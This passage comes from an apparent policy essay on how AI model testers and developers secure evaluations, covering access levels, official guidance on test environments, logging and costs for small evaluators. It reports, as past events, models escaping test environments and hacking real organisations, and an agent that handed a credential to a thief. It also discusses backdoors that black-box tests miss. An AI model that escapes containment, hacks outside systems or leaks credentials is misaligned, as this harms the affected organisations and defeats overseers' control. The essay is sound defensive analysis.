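The list also has no row for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk "high" when outsiders can change a model's internals. Isolated retraining would address part of the risk. A developer should also check that nothing a tester has altered can end up in the version it sells.

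The most demanding requirement for a small evaluator is the security assessment it must pass before getting access. Hurel and colleagues do not specify who should carry it out or what standard the evaluator must meet. If each developer ran its own assessment, an evaluator with five partners might have to answer the same questions five times. A developer could also fail an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

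A neutral assessor could write one report on a tester's security for all developers to use. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a separate body to oversee them, and security could be one of the conditions for accreditation. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. The same rule would be useful for a tester's security certificate, since a tester might double its staff or change its cloud provider soon after passing.

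An assessment also has to look at how researchers work in practice. An auditor approved the design of METR's controls, but the March theft happened on a computer outside the audited platform.

### What official guidance asks of test environments

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The US Center wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, and the American government published it on 16 October. It is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, according to ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), so it covers much of what testing bodies do.

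The agencies were responding to accidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies got out of test environments and hacked real organisations (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

The ten practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude cases in which an adversary directed the agent. If a foreign hacker planted instructions on a website and a test agent obeyed them, the agencies would treat the agent's action as "instructed" and so not as the primary cause of what they call a control incident. For ordinary attacks on computers, they refer readers to existing cyber security standards.

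Even so, about half of the guidance's ten technical controls would also get in a human intruder's way:

- **Minimum access for agents.** METR's thief got the key by asking one of the researcher's agents for it. An agent that never sees a key can't give it away.
- **Single-use machines.** If the tester destroys a machine after each test, an intruder's hidden way back in disappears with it.
- **A short list of approved internet addresses.** An intruder would find it harder to send stolen files out.
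- **Checks on channels for copying weights.** These matter only to the few testers that hold weights.
- **Good engineering practice.** Fixing ordinary security mistakes helps against agents and people alike.

The other controls, such as clear instructions for agents and ways to shut them down quickly, would do little against someone reading a researcher's email.

Restricting internet access can also weaken a test, because an agent confined to a few addresses may look less dangerous than it is. AISI originally left access open for this reason. Testers can build imitation websites for the agent, but there is not enough time to do so in a one-week test.

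The US guidance also encourages companies to have independent auditors check their controls. That should improve the controls, but it means another organisation has to keep a list of their weaknesses secure.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, followed on 12 November with guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance covers tests of models' hacking abilities and tests of AI for use in cyber defence. It focuses on agents that can run code, use credentials or reach a network, and on models with reduced safeguards.

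The Directorate advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to limit the agent's permissions, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Like the American agencies, it focuses mainly on containing agents. Of its recommendations, using short-lived credentials that testers can revoke quickly would help most against outside hackers.

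A testing body could follow both sets of guidance and still be easily fooled by a fake login page. The guidance's choice of subject is reasonable after the summer's accidents, but compliance doesn't prove that a tester can keep out a foreign state.

Hurel and colleagues note that under the EU's Code of Practice, developers promise outside evaluators access that includes, where appropriate, a model's internal parts and versions without safeguards. In return, evaluators are expected to have appropriate information security protocols and to agree to protect confidential commercial information. The developer and the evaluator have to work out what "appropriate" security means, much as they do with access.

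### Is security a good reason to limit access?

Hurel and colleagues say developers restrict testers' access out of concern for security. But according to a British government paper from September 2025 that they also cite, evaluators struggled to get information because companies worried about commercial secrets as well as security and privacy, and because AI developers lacked established ways of sharing it. A developer that cites security may therefore have motives that have little to do with hackers, such as protecting commercial secrets.

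Deeper access is still a security concern because it reveals more about the model. Grey-box testers may see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Researchers have used these to work out details of a model's size and design. Testers who can retrain a model or examine its filters produce records of how to defeat them. Someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues describe all these dangers, but argue that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce them and that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the remaining risk.

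Their case for deeper access is also strong. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in one out of every 10,000 answers to a certain question. A tester who asks it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing such an answer. The tester would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance. If the public later asked the question a million times, about 100 of the answers would contain the instructions. With log-probabilities, a tester who knew what wording to look for could calculate its likelihood directly.

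The tester in this example at least knows which question to ask. Black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, because a backdoor may activate only on a particular trigger. Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the tester has no time to repeat a surprising result.

Brundage and colleagues take a similar view of black-box tests that last a few weeks. Such tests can find glaring problems, but the auditor has to take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot uncover undisclosed models or deliberate concealment. The researchers want the leading developers to move soon to audits that last months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work from this change, so their argument is worth checking.

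Both papers argue more convincingly that thin tests are weak than that borrowed safeguards work well. Banks and merging companies use reading rooms, but that does not show that the rooms stop state hackers. Both papers appeared in January 2026, before the attacks on METR and the loss of control at AISI. A non-disclosure agreement deters a careless or dishonest tester, but it does not bind a foreign intelligence service. Heavy penalties for a breach might even tempt a small evaluator not to report one.

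Testers can get deeper access without holding more sensitive material. A tester who reads a full safety report on the developer's screen learns more than one who receives a summary by email, and has less for a hacker to steal. Developers therefore have a much stronger security argument against sending out copies than against letting testers view the material. That argument is weakest when a developer refuses even supervised access on its own premises.

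Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. An independent mediator could settle disputes quickly. A developer could still refuse for security reasons, but its report would show that something was missing.

### When the developer can watch the test

Moving a test onto the developer's systems protects secrets from hackers but may reveal the test to the developer. A company that saw the private questions could train its next model to answer them. It might also react to questions it disliked while the test was still running. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that keep the company from observing or influencing the work.

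AISI's no-logging guarantee conflicts with some of RUSI's controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns in testers' queries, and that both sides log and review sessions. A thorough review might catch a thief, but it would also show the developer how the test works, which the guarantee is meant to prevent.

The developer could record only which account connected, when, and how much it used. These records would probably have caught the thief in the METR case, but they might miss a spy who asked ten valuable questions during office hours. For such cases, the tester or a neutral third party could keep an encrypted copy of the questions and answers and open it only after a suspected theft. This copy would be worth stealing, so its holder should delete it by an early, fixed date.

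Reading documents at the developer's office threatens a tester's independence less than running tests there, because the developer already knows what the documents contain. The developer might learn which pages interest the tester, but that is far less useful than seeing the test questions. A tester could read documents at the office and run its private questions from its own computers through an API. This seems the best division for most black-box tests, at least until enclaves can handle large models.

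### The burden on small evaluators

The fixed costs of security fall hardest on small evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a light audit of a few weeks or months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose an evaluator spends a hypothetical $300,000 a year meeting developers' security rules. That would take up about 7% of its income if it did ten audits a year at $450,000 each, but two-thirds if it did only one.

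Strict rules could therefore drive out small specialists. Hackers would then have fewer evaluators to break into, but testing would also use fewer methods and depend more on the judgement of the evaluators that remained.

CyberScoop reports that some critics question why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR instead of established cyber security firms. Those firms probably have better defences, but they may know much less about how to find deception or biological risks in a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms could hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors. The specialists could then use the larger firm's secure systems, if the firm took responsibility for protecting them.

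Security can also use up testers' time, their scarcest resource. For example, vetting, new laptops and account set-up could take three days of a five-day test. Developers could finish these steps before the test begins. Standard contracts would also help, as would a permanent contact at each developer to arrange access. Charnock and colleagues recommend such a contact, partly because developers also struggle to find staff for outside tests.

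Developers could pay for evaluators' security, but this would make evaluators more dependent on the companies they judge. Money from a government or a common fund would avoid that. Small evaluators could share one well-protected testing centre. Regulators already run test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions, which Brundage and colleagues cite as precedents. A shared centre would spread the cost of round-the-clock monitoring and keep developers away from the private test questions. But it would also hold several evaluators' secrets in one place, so it would need defences closer to a leading developer's than to a small non-profit's.
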